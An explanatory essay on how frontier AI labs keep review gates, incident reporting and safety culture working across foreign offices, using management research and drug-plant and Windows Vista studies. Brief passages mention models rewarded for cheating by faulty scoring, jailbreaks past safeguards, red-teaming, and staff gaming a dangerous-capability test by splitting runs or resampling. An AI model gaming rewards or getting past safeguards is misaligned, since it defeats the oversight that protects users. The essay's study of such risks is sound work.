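# Keeping safety practices intact when frontier AI development is spread across foreign subsidiaries

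## Safety practices at a frontier lab and what moves abroad

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples, and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, builds large models through a division called Seed. All four have offices in several countries. Some offices mainly sell and support the product. In others, staff help train the models, test them and build their safeguards, so an office's location matters for safety as well as for business.

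Labs keep this work safe partly through routine. Someone has to approve a model before release, and someone has to record what went wrong and get the record to a person who can fix it. Staff have to take both duties seriously even when nobody is checking. Headquarters, meaning the unit that sets the lab's safety practices and holds final authority over them, may well have designed these routines for colleagues in the same building. The question is what happens to the routines when staff work in another country, with a local manager, different employment law and a working day that barely overlaps with that of headquarters.

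A review gate is a point at which work may not continue until named people or checks have approved it. If reviewers comment on a launch plan but the team can launch without their approval, the review is not a gate. A gate can be a committee, or a software permission that blocks a launch until a test passes.

An incident report is a record of a failure or near miss, sent to people who can investigate and act, so an entry in a log that nobody reads doesn't count. An example of a near miss is a tester noticing, the day before release, that someone had switched off a filter.

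Safety culture, which is harder to define, is the set of shared beliefs and habits that shape how people treat risk when no rule or supervisor is forcing them. For example, it affects whether an engineer who sees a strange test result late on a Friday, with no rule covering it, looks into it or goes home. Gates and reports both depend on these habits because reviewers can only judge what colleagues choose to tell them.

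Some jobs at a lab affect these practices more than others. Model work changes what a model can do or how it behaves, and includes training, evaluation and safeguards. It excludes sales, customer support and most "applied" roles, in which engineers help customers build something on an existing model. Applied engineers still matter for incident reporting, because they watch customers use the model and may be the first to see it fail.

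### Offices a lab owns and firms it hires

A captive centre is an office abroad that the company owns and staffs itself. The term comes from the outsourcing industry, where the alternative is to pay an outside contractor for the same work. Headquarters can choose the centre's manager, give its staff the same tools and promotion ladder as other employees, and change who reports to whom.

A contractor delivers what the contract specifies. If the contract doesn't require near misses to be reported, the lab will probably not hear of many, and a contractor who might lose the client has a reason to keep quiet about mistakes. In a joint venture, two or more owners share control, and each can assume that another is watching. A partner company is independent and has its own purposes. Anthropic, for instance, is working with two organisations, Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project, to test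 how well its models handle Indian languages and local tasks in farming and law. Anthropic can use the results but doesn't manage the people who produce them.

One site can involve several of these arrangements at once. *Model Safety Analyst*, ByteDance's advertisement for a job in Singapore, describes a team of company employees that works with internal researchers, outside experts and data vendors.

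This distinction affects how to read the evidence, because much of the research on work done abroad concerns suppliers and outside software firms. If a contractor's code has more defects than code written at home, the cause could be distance or the contract. If it is the contract, the finding overstates the danger for a captive centre. Such research can also understate the danger, since a company may audit suppliers because it doesn't trust them, but trust its own foreign office enough not to audit it.

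### One model from data to monitoring

Take an imaginary lab with headquarters in San Francisco that gives its London office part of the work on a new model.

The work starts with staff collecting and filtering enormous amounts of text, code and images, from which the model will learn. There should be a gate before training begins, where someone approves the data and confirms that staff removed what the lab meant to exclude, such as instructions for making dangerous pathogens. An incident at this stage might be discovering that the training data contains test questions, which will inflate the model's later scores. Mistakes at this stage are expensive to undo because the lab may have to train the model again.

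Training has several steps, and ByteDance reportedly reorganised its Seed division roughly around them. According to TechNode, Seed set up one department for pretraining data, one for reinforcement learning and two for post-training. In pretraining, the model learns general patterns by predicting what comes next in its data. In reinforcement learning, it tries tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. Post-training shapes the model for a purpose, with one Seed department covering business and agent uses and the other consumer chat.

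According to OpenAI's *Researcher, Training*, its Training team produces the models that the rest of the company uses. Errors in training therefore spread widely, so a lab needs to require approval before a large run starts and again whenever the model turns out more capable than its builders expected. Reportable events include unauthorized copying of the model and faults in the scoring system that reward the model for cheating.

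Evaluation comes next, though in practice it overlaps with training. Evaluators measure what the model can do and how it tends to behave. Some of them do red-teaming, deliberately attacking the model to find its weak points. ByteDance's Singapore analysts are responsible for working out whether a safety problem came from training, later fine-tuning or the way a product uses the model, and for making changes based on what they find. The gate is the decision that the results are good enough to proceed. In the imaginary lab, the people who ran the tests are in London and the person who decides is in San Francisco, so a sound decision depends on an accurate report from London. A test run on the wrong version of the model deserves an incident report even if the model passed.

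Safeguards are the protections around the finished model. They include written rules, human reviewers, and classifiers, which are smaller programs that flag harmful requests or answers. The duties in OpenAI's *Data Scientist, Safety*, a London role, include improving such systems and weighing false alarms against misses. That trade-off often depends on the score at which a classifier blocks a request. Changing this score looks like routine maintenance but can let through a great deal of harm, so it needs its own approval step. A jailbreak, a trick that gets a user past the safeguards, should be reported.

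The safety check most people think of is the one before release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the testing before the launch of its model Fable 5. Over several weeks, the company's teams, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, one that defeats the safeguards very broadly, though Anthropic thought it likely that somebody eventually would. So part of the evidence for that release would have come from another country even if every Anthropic employee had worked in one building.

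After release, the lab monitors how the model is used. Anthropic relied on monitoring to catch the jailbreaks it expected, and it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that staff could study attacks. Monitoring also requires someone with the authority to restrict or withdraw a model that is already earning money. Many incident reports should begin at this stage, often far from headquarters, with an engineer at a customer's office in Dublin or Singapore.

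### Where the labs do this work in 2026

Foreign model work is best documented in London. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that London would be its largest research hub outside San Francisco. Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US* put the team at around 30 researchers, who had already contributed to the model GPT-5.2 and the coding assistant Codex. OpenAI promised that they would "own key components of OpenAI's frontier model development", naming data, evaluation, alignment (making a model do what people intend) and reliability.

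That covers much of the sequence above. But a team can own the evaluation of a model without the power to hold the model back, and OpenAI's promise covered the work but not who approves a release. The company's recruitment is consistent with the announcement. The Training post, which involves work on the architecture of its flagship models, must be done from the London office, while an advertised alignment research post can be in either San Francisco or London.

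OpenAI's Dublin office is a different case. In October 2026 the company said it would add 200 jobs there and build an applied AI lab (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI adds 200 Dublin jobs and builds its second applied AI lab*). It then had just over 120 employees in Ireland and planned to hire 450. The word "lab" is misleading, because the unit's engineers will help customers build on existing models and will do no research. The first applied AI lab is in Singapore, where OpenAI plans more than 200 roles for technical specialists and "forward-deployed" engineers, who work closely with customers, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board. Both sites are large by headcount, but hardly any of their work meets the definition of model work.

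Anthropic's offices vary just as much. In April 2026 it had more than 200 employees in London, about 60 of them AI safety researchers, according to its regional head Pip White (Mobile World Live, *Anthropic unveils large London office expansion*, 2026). It has since taken space there for 800 people, roughly four times its headcount (Constantin, *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why*, 2026). Its small Zurich office concentrates on research under the AI scientist Neil Houlsby. Anthropic calls Paris and Munich hubs for commercial growth, policy and partnerships.

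When Anthropic opened its Bengaluru office, it also described a "company-wide" effort to gather better training data in ten Indian languages, which had improved its models. Gathering training data is model work, but Anthropic didn't say that anyone in India had carried it out. It gave the India team applied work, helping businesses and startups design and build products with Claude. It also plans to hire locally for "a wide array of roles", which may or may not come to include model work.

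Singapore has both sorts of office, depending on the company. Anthropic opened one there in October 2026 and did not disclose its headcount (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*). The first four jobs it advertised, in June, were in finance, product support and economic research, and the regional head of accounting was to report to a manager in Dublin (Asia News Network, *Anthropic looks to set up shop in Singapore*). A foreign site can therefore report to headquarters through another foreign site. Anthropic also signed an agreement with Singapore's government that covers model evaluation and incident response (CNA, 2026, *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government*), but this doesn't show that any Anthropic evaluator works in the city.

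Google DeepMind, by contrast, does model work in Singapore. In *We're expanding our presence in Singapore to advance AI*, its chief operating officer, Ibrahim (2025), announced a research lab there whose purposes include advancing the core capabilities of Gemini, Google's main model. The Edge Singapore reported that the local team had contributed to Gemini 3, but it is unclear how much. Ibrahim wrote that DeepMind's Asia-Pacific staff had more than doubled in a year but did not give the starting number.

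Tech.eu put DeepMind's British staff at about 2,000, a figure that covers every kind of employee, compared with OpenAI's 30 researchers. London is abroad for a parent company in California, but for much of DeepMind's history, researchers in London made the important decisions about their own work. Google's 2026 move of AI leadership to California bears on whether London or California now counts as headquarters.

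ByteDance Seed has labs in the US, Singapore and China, and in February 2026 it was advertising nearly 100 American jobs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ByteDance Building Out Artificial Intelligence Team in US* (2026). Some of the work was "producing international data" for its language models. A recruitment drive for Seed's foundation models listed Singapore, San Jose and Seattle alongside four Chinese cities. The Singapore safety team described earlier also trains Seed's models to behave more safely, so ByteDance does both evaluation and safety training outside China.

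### What the companies leave out

Few of these figures separate model work from everything else. When OpenAI signed a partnership with the British government, it counted over 100 staff in London across research, engineering and "go-to-market functions", but gave no breakdown. Its UK subsidiary's accounts for 2025 give slightly more detail. Ingham (2026) reported in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* that the subsidiary had an average of 110 employees and research and development costs of £117.8 million, up from £48.2 million the year before. The subsidiary does commercial work and research, and charges the research to its parent.

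Split among 30 researchers, that research bill comes to nearly £4 million each, far more than the £2.3 million average for all staff. The dates don't quite match, since the count of researchers is from early 2026. Most likely, the bill also covers engineers and costs other than pay, and more than 30 people in London do model work, though nobody outside the company can say how many.

A foreign site may be where a lab's safety work is strongest. Sixty safety researchers is a large group, and if OpenAI does what it announced, its London staff will be responsible for much of the testing that San Francisco uses to judge whether a model is safe. The concern would then be whether headquarters acts on the site's findings. The announcements, accounts and job advertisements don't show whether safety work is stronger or weaker abroad, because they give locations and duties but don't compare how a lab's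 gates, reports or habits work from one site to the next.

Strong staff abroad also need access to the model, and a government can take that access away. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country and including its own employees, from the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The administration lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Under the order as Anthropic described it, a British safety researcher in the London office could not lawfully have tested either model.

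## How a foreign unit adopts, adapts or only formally accepts a headquarters practice

A foreign site with access to the model will receive rules from headquarters about how to work on it. Management researchers have studied for decades how foreign sites respond to such rules, nearly always in companies outside AI. Much of their work focuses on the difference between doing what a rule requires and believing in it. Headquarters can rarely see that difference from the paperwork.

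### Policy, practice and result

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many of their formal rules and departments because outsiders expect them, whether or not they help with the work. A company with a safety department, for example, looks more trustworthy to regulators and customers. But rules adopted for this reason can get in the way of the work, so organisations keep them on paper and let staff carry on as before. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. Decoupling works only if nobody checks closely, since an inspection would expose the gap. Managers instead assume in good faith that everyone is doing their job.

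Meyer and Rowan had in mind an organisation facing the public. A foreign office also faces headquarters, and it can decouple there too, by formally accepting a practice without following it in its daily work.

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish two kinds of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, staff don't follow the rule. In means–ends decoupling, staff follow the rule but it doesn't achieve its purpose. They think means–ends decoupling is now the more common and more serious problem. They argue that when nobody can see whether an activity works, organisations repeatedly reform it, build more and more internal structure to monitor it, and often divert resources from their core goals.

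An AI lab could easily have both problems. If its London office skips a test for dangerous capabilities, there is a gap between policy and practice. If London runs the test every time but the test can't detect the danger, the gap is between means and ends. London is not to blame for that second gap, because headquarters uses the same bad test. Moving work abroad therefore mainly adds a risk that staff won't follow the rule. It can also make a good test ineffective, if the foreign team builds something the test's designers didn't anticipate.

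A unit can also fall short of a practice it has formally accepted without being dishonest. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinationals and found that firms under identical outside pressure decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where responses arose locally, without coordination across the firm, some gaps were deliberate and others emerged unintentionally. Gondo and Amis (2013), in *Variations in practice adoption*, likewise argue that people don't always choose consciously how far to adopt a practice. The remedy depends on the cause, because a warning against cheating is of little use to a team that misread the instructions.

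### Belief as well as compliance

Researchers who study how practices pass from a parent company to a foreign unit usually start from a model that the management scholar Tatiana Kostova published in 1999. She counted a transfer as successful when staff at the receiving unit take the practice for granted, which involves both implementation and internalisation. Implementation is how far the unit follows the practice's formal rules, which shows in what people do. *Practice adoption in MNCS* (Kunisch, Leicht-Deobald and colleagues, 2026) follows Kostova in defining internalisation as how far staff "see the value of using this practice" and treat it as part of who they are at work.

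Safety work needs both. An engineer who only implements a test for five dangerous abilities has finished the job, even after noticing signs of a sixth. (Whether a site's work is any good is a separate matter, on which comparisons of factories and software teams have more to offer.)

In Kostova's model, whether a practice transfers successfully depends on the host country, the organisation and the unit's relationship with its parent. The country's influence comes from its laws, what people there already know about such practices, and what they think is right. An organisation takes up a practice more easily if it is used to learning new methods or if its existing habits resemble the new one. The relationship with the parent matters because staff judge an instruction partly by who sent it.

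### Two demands on one office

A foreign unit has to be acceptable to both its parent company and its host country, and their demands can conflict. Researchers call this institutional duality. For example, headquarters might require every incident report to name the engineer who made the mistake, while local law or custom is strongly against naming people. The site's manager then has to go against one of them, unless the site can appear to satisfy both.

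A foreign unit can satisfy headquarters without disrupting local work through ceremonial adoption, which means carrying out a practice's formal steps without believing in its value. Earlier researchers had described this as a way of protecting subsidiaries, and in *Ceremonial implementation at overseas locations*, Fushimi (2024) examined how that protection arises, lasts and breaks down. Fushimi studied the overseas offices of a government development agency, so conflicting demands from headquarters and the local setting aren't limited to businesses.

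*Institutional duality and human resource management practice in foreign subsidiaries of multinationals* (2021) argues, using a survey of 1,196 firms in ten countries, that a subsidiary's response to a headquarters practice depends on the kind of practice and on the particular pairing of home and host country. A lab therefore can't infer how its Dublin subsidiary will treat incident reports from how it treated the expenses policy.

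A company can also try to change the local conditions around a practice. Fortwengel (2017), in *Practice Transfer in Organizations*, followed two German companies that took apprenticeship training to the United States, where firms mostly hire unskilled or semi-skilled workers and train them on the job. Both succeeded. One company acted alone and kept the training close to its own needs, but found it very hard and expensive to win outside support. The other joined a network of local organisations, which brought support more easily but forced it to compromise on the training itself. Labs may face the same trade-off when they build safety testing with a host government, as Anthropic has agreed to do in Singapore. Local partners can give a practice legitimacy in the country, but they will also have views about what it should contain.

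### The survey of 104 sites

Kostova and Roth (2002), in *Adoption of an organizational practice by subsidiaries of multinational corporations*, tested these ideas on a quality-management practice in a single multinational. They surveyed 534 managers and 3,238 other employees at 104 sites in ten countries. The other employees' responses make the survey valuable, because people who have to use a practice every day have less reason than the managers responsible for it to say that it is going well.

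The survey had nine questions on implementation and seven on internalisation. Kunisch and colleagues reused these scales with small changes. In their version, one implementation question is about whether employees "use the mandated practice as intended". The internalisation questions are about whether the respondent really cares about the practice and its future, and would put in much more effort than normal to help it succeed. Both scales rely on self-reports, the first of conduct and the second of attitude.

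Kostova and Roth looked at the host country and the site's relationship with its parent to explain the differences between sites. They broke that relationship down into dependence, trust and identification. Dependence is how much a site needs its parent's money, technology or approval. It gives staff a reason to comply with a practice even if they don't agree with it. Trust makes it easier for staff to believe that headquarters means well and that the practice is worth having. Identification means that staff see themselves as part of the parent company, so its practices already feel partly their own.

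Kostova and Roth report general support for their model, which combines the influence of the host country with that of the foreign unit's relationship with headquarters. This doesn't prove every part of the model, and it would be a mistake to treat dependence, trust and identification as equally strong.

Sites also differed in the mix of conduct and belief. Active adopters were high on both and minimal adopters low on both. In the assent group, staff approved of the practice but did little of it. In the ceremonial group, they carried out the steps without much belief. (Kunisch and colleagues swap these last two labels in one part of their analysis, but use "ceremonial" in the ordinary sense in their discussion.)

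The model implies that a site is most likely to accept a practice only formally when it can't realistically refuse, the practice makes little sense to people in the host country, and staff don't trust headquarters. A lab's captive centre almost always meets the first condition, because headquarters can cut off its models, computing power and budget. Headquarters will therefore nearly always get some kind of compliance, but whether it gets more than that depends on whether the practice makes sense locally and staff trust headquarters.

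Every site in the study had the same parent company and received the same practice, so neither can explain why the sites differed. But it's unclear from the results what a more forceful or more trusted parent would have achieved. Ten countries is also a small sample for judging how much the country matters. And a survey can't easily separate cause from effect, since staff may adopt a practice because they trust headquarters, or come to trust headquarters because the practice turned out well.

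People tend to believe in practices that visibly work. When a factory improves its quality control, staff can see defects fall, but a dangerous-capability test mostly produces a delay followed by a pass. I therefore expect belief to be harder to sustain at an AI site than in this company, and trust in headquarters to matter more, because staff have less other evidence that the practice works.

### When headquarters hardly tries, and when staff resist

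All this assumes that headquarters wants the practice to work, which Collings and Dick (2011) questioned using a case study of an American multinational in Ireland. They argued that a parent may transfer a practice to guard against longer-term economic and social losses rather than to make the subsidiary more efficient, and may then put little effort into it. Staff at the subsidiary who correctly judge that headquarters cares little about the practice can then adopt it only ceremonially, even if they have no objection to it.

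Safety practices exist to prevent losses, so a lab should worry about subsidiaries that accept them only formally. The lab may need a policy at every site to satisfy a regulator or an insurer, and local managers will soon notice whether anyone at headquarters ever asks about it. Collings and Dick's case shows that purely formal acceptance can happen, but not how often.

*Practice transfer in MNCs* (Bjerregaard, Linneberg and Lauring, 2016) describes a Danish dairy firm that had bought a British one two years earlier. Headquarters tried hard to run the British firm the Danish way, with three levels of management instead of seven, more training, and more independence for workers, but staff resisted. One of the researchers spent three months there and interviewed 28 Danes and 62 Britons.

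The flat structure lasted under Danish managers but quickly disappeared under British ones. An average for the whole subsidiary would have hidden this difference. The Danish hygiene standards also required middle managers to wear a uniform that made them look like their subordinates. British managers appeared to comply fully when the Danish manager was present, but changed back into shirt and tie as soon as the Danish manager left the room.

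Bjerregaard and colleagues attribute the conflict to job cuts, though both the Danes and the British tended to explain it by national character. The company had dismissed more than a tenth of its British employees while Danes were taking management posts, so British managers had good reason to defend a hierarchy in which they had a place. The Danes responded to the resistance by becoming curt and imposing specific procedures. That produced more resistance, and a change meant to give workers independence came to look like another order from above. Relations worsened over time, so a survey in the first month could have made them look much better.

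This was a takeover in a shrinking market, and some British staff may have been guarded with a Danish interviewer. The AI offices in London and Singapore are mostly growing, and their staff have less to fear. But people judge a new practice partly by the changes that come with it. If a lab introduces a review gate at a site in the same month it moves the site's most interesting projects to California, staff may well see the gate as part of the demotion.

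### Local managers, written rules and distance

If adoption depends on the manager, it would help to know which managers succeed. In 2013, Kunisch and colleagues surveyed 130 managers at a company based in Switzerland, with about 14,000 employees and operations in six European countries. Each manager was responsible for the local adoption of one of 24 practices that headquarters had rolled out, such as a new financial reporting procedure or a customer database.

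The trait they measured, core self-evaluation, is a person's basic sense of being worthy, capable and in control. Managers who scored one standard deviation higher on it reported 0.27 standard deviations more implementation and 0.20 more internalisation. These effects are moderate and may be inflated, because managers rated their own success and confident people tend to rate themselves favourably.

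More surprisingly, managers who reported more written procedures and stricter enforcement also reported more implementation (0.28) and more internalisation (0.20), rather than the empty compliance that strict rules might be expected to produce. A manager's personality also seemed to matter less under strict rules, though this result fell just short of statistical significance. If so, strict rules might help a lab that can't be sure of hiring an exceptional site manager.

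Managers' personal ties to headquarters had no clear relationship of their own with implementation or internalisation. The researchers scored these ties by giving each manager a point for having a mentor at headquarters, a point for having worked there for over a year, a point for visiting at least monthly and a point for attending corporate training. Ties did appear to strengthen the link between confidence and internalisation, but this effect weakened and lost statistical significance when the researchers tested all the influences together.

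Kunisch and colleagues measured cultural distance, meaning differences between countries in values such as attitudes to hierarchy. Managers' confidence mattered more for internalisation in the culturally distant countries, perhaps because people there had fewer shared assumptions to fall back on. Culturally distant sites also reported more internalisation overall, but they were nearly always the small sites, and with only six countries the effects of cultural distance and size can't be separated. Every site was within two hours' travel of headquarters, so the findings don't show how a nine-hour time difference or a flight from Singapore to San Francisco would affect internalisation.

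The Swiss company's documents also provide a rough check on the worry that Collings and Dick raised. In them, the company classed some practices as serving governance, control and reporting, and others as creating value, and managers reported adopting both kinds about equally. I find this only mildly reassuring, because headquarters soon notices when a subsidiary's financial figures are missing, but nobody notices when a near miss goes unreported.

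Two more of the study's results seem important for supervising a distant site. Implementation and internalisation had a correlation of 0.41 (where 1 would be perfect agreement), so whether staff follow a practice is a poor guide to whether they believe in it. When headquarters staff rated how formal and strict the rules were for the same practices, their ratings had a correlation of only 0.19 with the local managers' ratings. Kunisch and colleagues take this as support for their measure because the correlation is positive, but it also means that headquarters staff and local managers had quite different impressions of the same rules.

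They add that very confident managers may resist a practice they think is wrong for local conditions, or reinterpret it to suit themselves. At a site with dozens of safety researchers, such a manager will sometimes be right that the practice doesn't fit.

### One rule, five outcomes

Suppose a lab in San Francisco has a team in Singapore that fine-tunes existing models by training them further on narrower data. Fine-tuning can give a model dangerous knowledge or weaken its safeguards, so headquarters requires a dangerous-capability test before any run above a certain computing budget. The team fine-tunes a small trial copy on a sample of the planned data, asks it 300 questions about making weapons, and sends the answers to a reviewer in San Francisco. The full run cannot start until the reviewer approves it.

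Under **full adoption**, the team draws a fair sample, waits for approval and postpones the run if the answers are worrying. Researchers show most clearly that they believe in the test when they ask for it without being required to. For example, one who plans a run on virology papers just under the budget asks for the test anyway. Every large run in the computing log has an earlier approval, the sample matches the data the team later used, and the records include a few tests that nobody required. Full adoption still doesn't prove that the 300 questions are the right ones. To check that, the lab has to compare test results with what its models later turn out to be able to do.

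**Sound adaptation.** The questions are in English, but the Singapore model is for people who write in Malay and Mandarin. Because a model may refuse a request in one language and grant it in another, the team adds translations and keeps the originals. It runs the old and new versions on the same five models and sends headquarters the results with a request to approve the change. *How are practices made to vary?* (Ansari, Reinecke and Spaan, 2014) describes how some companies plan for such changes. The evidence of sound adaptation is the side-by-side comparison and an approval dated before the team began relying on the new version.

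**Harmful adaptation.** The reviewer is asleep for most of Singapore's working day, and 40 of the questions have long answers that an expert must mark by hand. The team drops those 40 to save time. It means no harm and may even tell headquarters that it has "streamlined" the test. But those were the questions that tested whether the model could guide someone through a whole procedure, and the other 260 mostly test recall. Every run still has a score and an approval. The change log looks much as it would for the translations, but contains no comparison. To find the damage, someone has to run the full test on saved copies of models that passed the short one.

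A foreign unit may also **reject** the practice. If the head of the Singapore office says openly that the team will rely on its own judgement, headquarters knows about the refusal and can argue, give way or cut off the computing power. Quiet rejection is worse because headquarters may not notice it. The team could divide one large run into four, each just under the budget and starting from the model the previous run produced. There would be no test records to reveal this, but the computing log would reveal it, provided that headquarters can read the log directly and doesn't depend on Singapore for a summary.

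In **ceremonial adoption**, the team runs all 300 questions on the right data and sends the reviewer the results on time, but nobody in Singapore thinks the results matter. The team has already reserved the computers and promised a customer a date. When a score is high, somebody keeps drawing new samples until one scores lower, then sends only that result.

If headquarters looks only at approvals, it can't distinguish this from full adoption. A complete log of attempts would help, because repeats would cluster after high scores and rarely follow low ones. A site that has never postponed a run also deserves a closer look, although its models may have been safe. It is worth asking staff what they think of the test, as Kostova and Roth did, but they can easily hide their real opinion because they know which answer is expected. The best evidence is how the site responds to a bad result. Headquarters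 may have to arrange one by secretly giving the site data that it knows will produce a high score, and then see whether anyone calls San Francisco.

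## Whether work done abroad is worse: plants and software compared

A lab would have less reason to worry about what a foreign site's staff believe if it could show that their work was as good as the work done at home. Showing this requires comparing similar work at both sites within the same company, using a measure of quality that the foreign site doesn't supply itself. AI labs have published no such comparison. Researchers have come close in two other industries, and their results seem to conflict. American drug companies' plants in Puerto Rico did worse than the same companies' plants on the mainland, but Microsoft's Windows Vista was barely less reliable where engineers at different sites had worked on the same file.

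### Thirty pairs of drug plants

In 2011 the management researchers John Gray, Aleda Roth and Michael Leiblein compared 30 drug plants in Puerto Rico with 30 on the US mainland. They matched each Puerto Rican plant with one that belonged to the same company and made the same or similar drugs, according to Medical Xpress' *Quality problems more likely in offshore drug plants, study finds* (2011). The matching removes much of the effect of ownership, since a careless company would presumably be careless in both places. Fierce Pharma's *Study finds quality risk gap between U.S., Puerto Rico plants* adds that the Puerto Rican plants belonged to 16 American companies, which ran them without contractors. The plants were therefore close to captive centres, though Puerto Rico is a US territory with the same drug regulator as the mainland.

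Gray and his colleagues measured quality using inspection records from 1994 to 2007 kept by that regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Its inspectors visit plants and list departures from "good manufacturing practices", the precautions that make a defective drug less likely. An inspection ends in no action, voluntary action for minor problems, or official action for major ones, which the company must correct or face sanctions. The researchers asked four experts to turn these outcomes into a score. One had worked at the FDA for 34 years, and the others had long experience of quality control at large manufacturers.

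The Puerto Rican plants scored significantly worse on "quality risk", which Ohio State University's *Assessing The Quality Risk of Offshore Manufacturing* defines as a plant's tendency to break good manufacturing practices. This is a proxy for the chance of a faulty product, as the study did not count faulty pills.

When announcing the result, Gray said a patient's chance of getting a bad drug from a Puerto Rican plant was "slightly greater, but still very low", and called this "a small practical difference for consumers". Gray thought the gap could still be a substantial problem for the companies, because a single error that hurts patients or leads to a recall is extremely expensive. An AI lab is in much the same position, since one missed test could matter more than hundreds done well.

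### What could explain the gap

The researchers tested three explanations: the plant's distance from headquarters, the education of the local population, and the number of similar plants nearby. None was related to quality. Ohio State University's summary lists all three as findings, and Pharma Manufacturing's *From the Editor* (2011) says the risk rises with distance, but both probably mistook the paper's hypotheses for its results, because the announcement says these factors made no difference. The distance result is weaker than it sounds, though, since a company in New Jersey and one in California both need a flight to reach San Juan.

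Gray and his colleagues concluded that headquarters had trouble passing on what it knew, mainly because of differences in language and values. Quality control depends on tacit knowledge, which people have but can't easily write down. For example, an experienced operator may notice that a reading looks wrong even though it is within the limits. One manager at a Puerto Rican plant told Gray, "No one here knows what it looks like to run a world-class operation". Gray suggested rotating in managers and line workers from mainland plants with good records, because manuals alone wouldn't be enough.

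This explanation is plausible, but it rests mainly on ruling out alternatives, and the researchers could rule out only those they had thought of and could measure. Gray accepted that something unique to Puerto Rico might be responsible. One candidate is the loss of a tax credit that had drawn drug companies to the island. Congress voted in 1996 to phase it out over ten years, almost all of which fall within the study's period. A company that expects to leave may stop investing in a plant or lose its best staff. Matching plants by owner doesn't control for this, because the change affected only the Puerto Rican plant in each pair.

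Staff may also have known the right procedure and skipped it. According to Pharma Manufacturing's account of the paper, employees at a distant plant are hard to monitor and may choose a subtle breach of procedure over a late delivery. An inspector would record the same violation whether staff didn't know the procedure or chose to skip it, but sending experienced people to teach it would do little in the second case.

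*The Effect of Language Differences and National Culture on Operational Process Compliance* (2014) later tested part of the original explanation on drug plants in several countries, most of them Western. It reports that plants complied less well where the local language differed from that of headquarters. It found only limited evidence that national culture directly affected compliance, though a match between the local culture and that of headquarters was associated with better compliance on some dimensions. The language part of the explanation therefore has more support than the part about values. But a language barrier hampers both teaching and supervision, and the study can't show which of these problems accounts for the lower compliance.

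This is mildly reassuring for California labs with offices in London and Dublin. ByteDance has more reason for concern because its model work spans China, Singapore and the US.

Gray has since worked on a study of generic drugs that measured quality by harm to patients rather than by inspections. ScienceAlert reports that the study covered 2,443 drugs and found 54% more serious adverse events, such as hospitalisation, with those made in India than with those made in the US. Older generics accounted for the result, according to the Kelley School of Business. That suggests location wasn't the whole cause, and pressure to cut costs on old, cheap drugs may have contributed. The Indian and American drugs also generally came from different companies, so the study is weaker evidence than the Puerto Rican pairs of what happens inside one firm.

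Foreign locations differ too much to be treated as one category. In recent FDA figures summarised by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, 98% of inspections in Europe ended without official action, the highest share, compared with 93% in China and 87% in India. Many different companies own these plants, but the variation is still a reason not to apply a result from Puerto Rico to Zurich.

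### Windows Vista

*Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, 2009) studied Windows Vista, which a few thousand Microsoft developers in Asia, Europe and North America wrote without outside contractors. For more than 3,000 program files, the researchers knew who had made each change, where that person worked, and how often the file failed in the six months after release.

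The researchers called a file collocated if at least three quarters of its changes came from one place, and distributed otherwise. They tried defining "one place" as a building, a campus and a whole region. Distributed files had 9.2% more failures, but they also tended to have more developers. After the researchers allowed for that, the difference fell to 4.6%, with a p-value of .056. If spreading the work had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about one time in 18.

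The researchers also compared each degree of separation with files written in a single building:

| Where the file's developers worked | Difference in failures | After allowing for number of developers |
|---|---|---|
| Different buildings, same cafeteria | +15.1% | +2.6% |
| Different cafeterias, same campus | +16.3% | +3.9% |
| Different campuses, same area | +12.6% | +6.3% |
| Different areas, same continent | +2.6% | +8.3% |
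| Different continents | −5.1% | −3.9% |

In the last column, only the increases of 3.9% and 6.3% are statistically significant. Files developed across an ocean had slightly fewer failures than files developed in one building, although they should have had the most if distance caused the extra failures.

This breakdown also makes the 9.2% figure hard to interpret. Bird and colleagues say it comes from drawing the line between regions, which is hard to reconcile with the good record of the intercontinental files. But wherever they drew the line, the increase stayed below 17%, and below 9% after they adjusted for the number of developers.

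Managers might have kept the difficult files in one place and spread out the easy ones, which would have hidden any harm from distributing the work. To check, the researchers compared the two groups of files on size, complexity, connections to other files and frequency of change, and found very little difference.

The study counted a file as collocated if it was written entirely in one building, whether that building was in Hyderabad, India, or at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond. It therefore tests whether mixing sites does harm, not whether a foreign site's work is worse than headquarters' work. If the Hyderabad-only files had been much worse than the Redmond-only ones, the main result wouldn't have shown it. Those files would have raised the failure rate of the collocated group, making the mixed files look better by comparison.

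Other researchers later argued that the kinds of file in the study had biased the result. Kocaguneli, Zimmermann and colleagues responded by rechecking the question on Office 2010 in *Distributed Development Considered Harmful?* (2013). They found a statistically significant difference between distributed and collocated software, but it was so small that they told practitioners not to worry about it. The results for the two products were much the same, though both products came from the same company and the studies shared some researchers.

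### How Microsoft organised the work

Bird and colleagues asked managers and experienced developers why spreading the work had done so little harm, and much of the answer concerned relations between sites. The sites had worked together for years and had equivalent pay scales and benefits, and staff had no reason to fear that their site would close if another did well. In the Danish takeover of a British dairy firm, by contrast, job cuts made a new practice threatening.

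Early in the project, some engineers and executives moved from Redmond to Hyderabad. Many had been at Microsoft for more than ten years, and most were originally from India. They knew how the company worked, colleagues in Redmond already trusted them, and they could explain each side to the other. They made up only a small part of the Indian workforce. Other engineers travelled between sites for important meetings. The sites also held daily status calls and took turns, week by week, staying late or coming in early for them.

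Every engineer used the same tools to store code, build the product and track defects. They combined new code with the rest in small steps, so problems appeared early. All sites had the same release date and milestones. Each file had a single owner from design to maintenance, and on average one engineer made 49% of the changes to a file.

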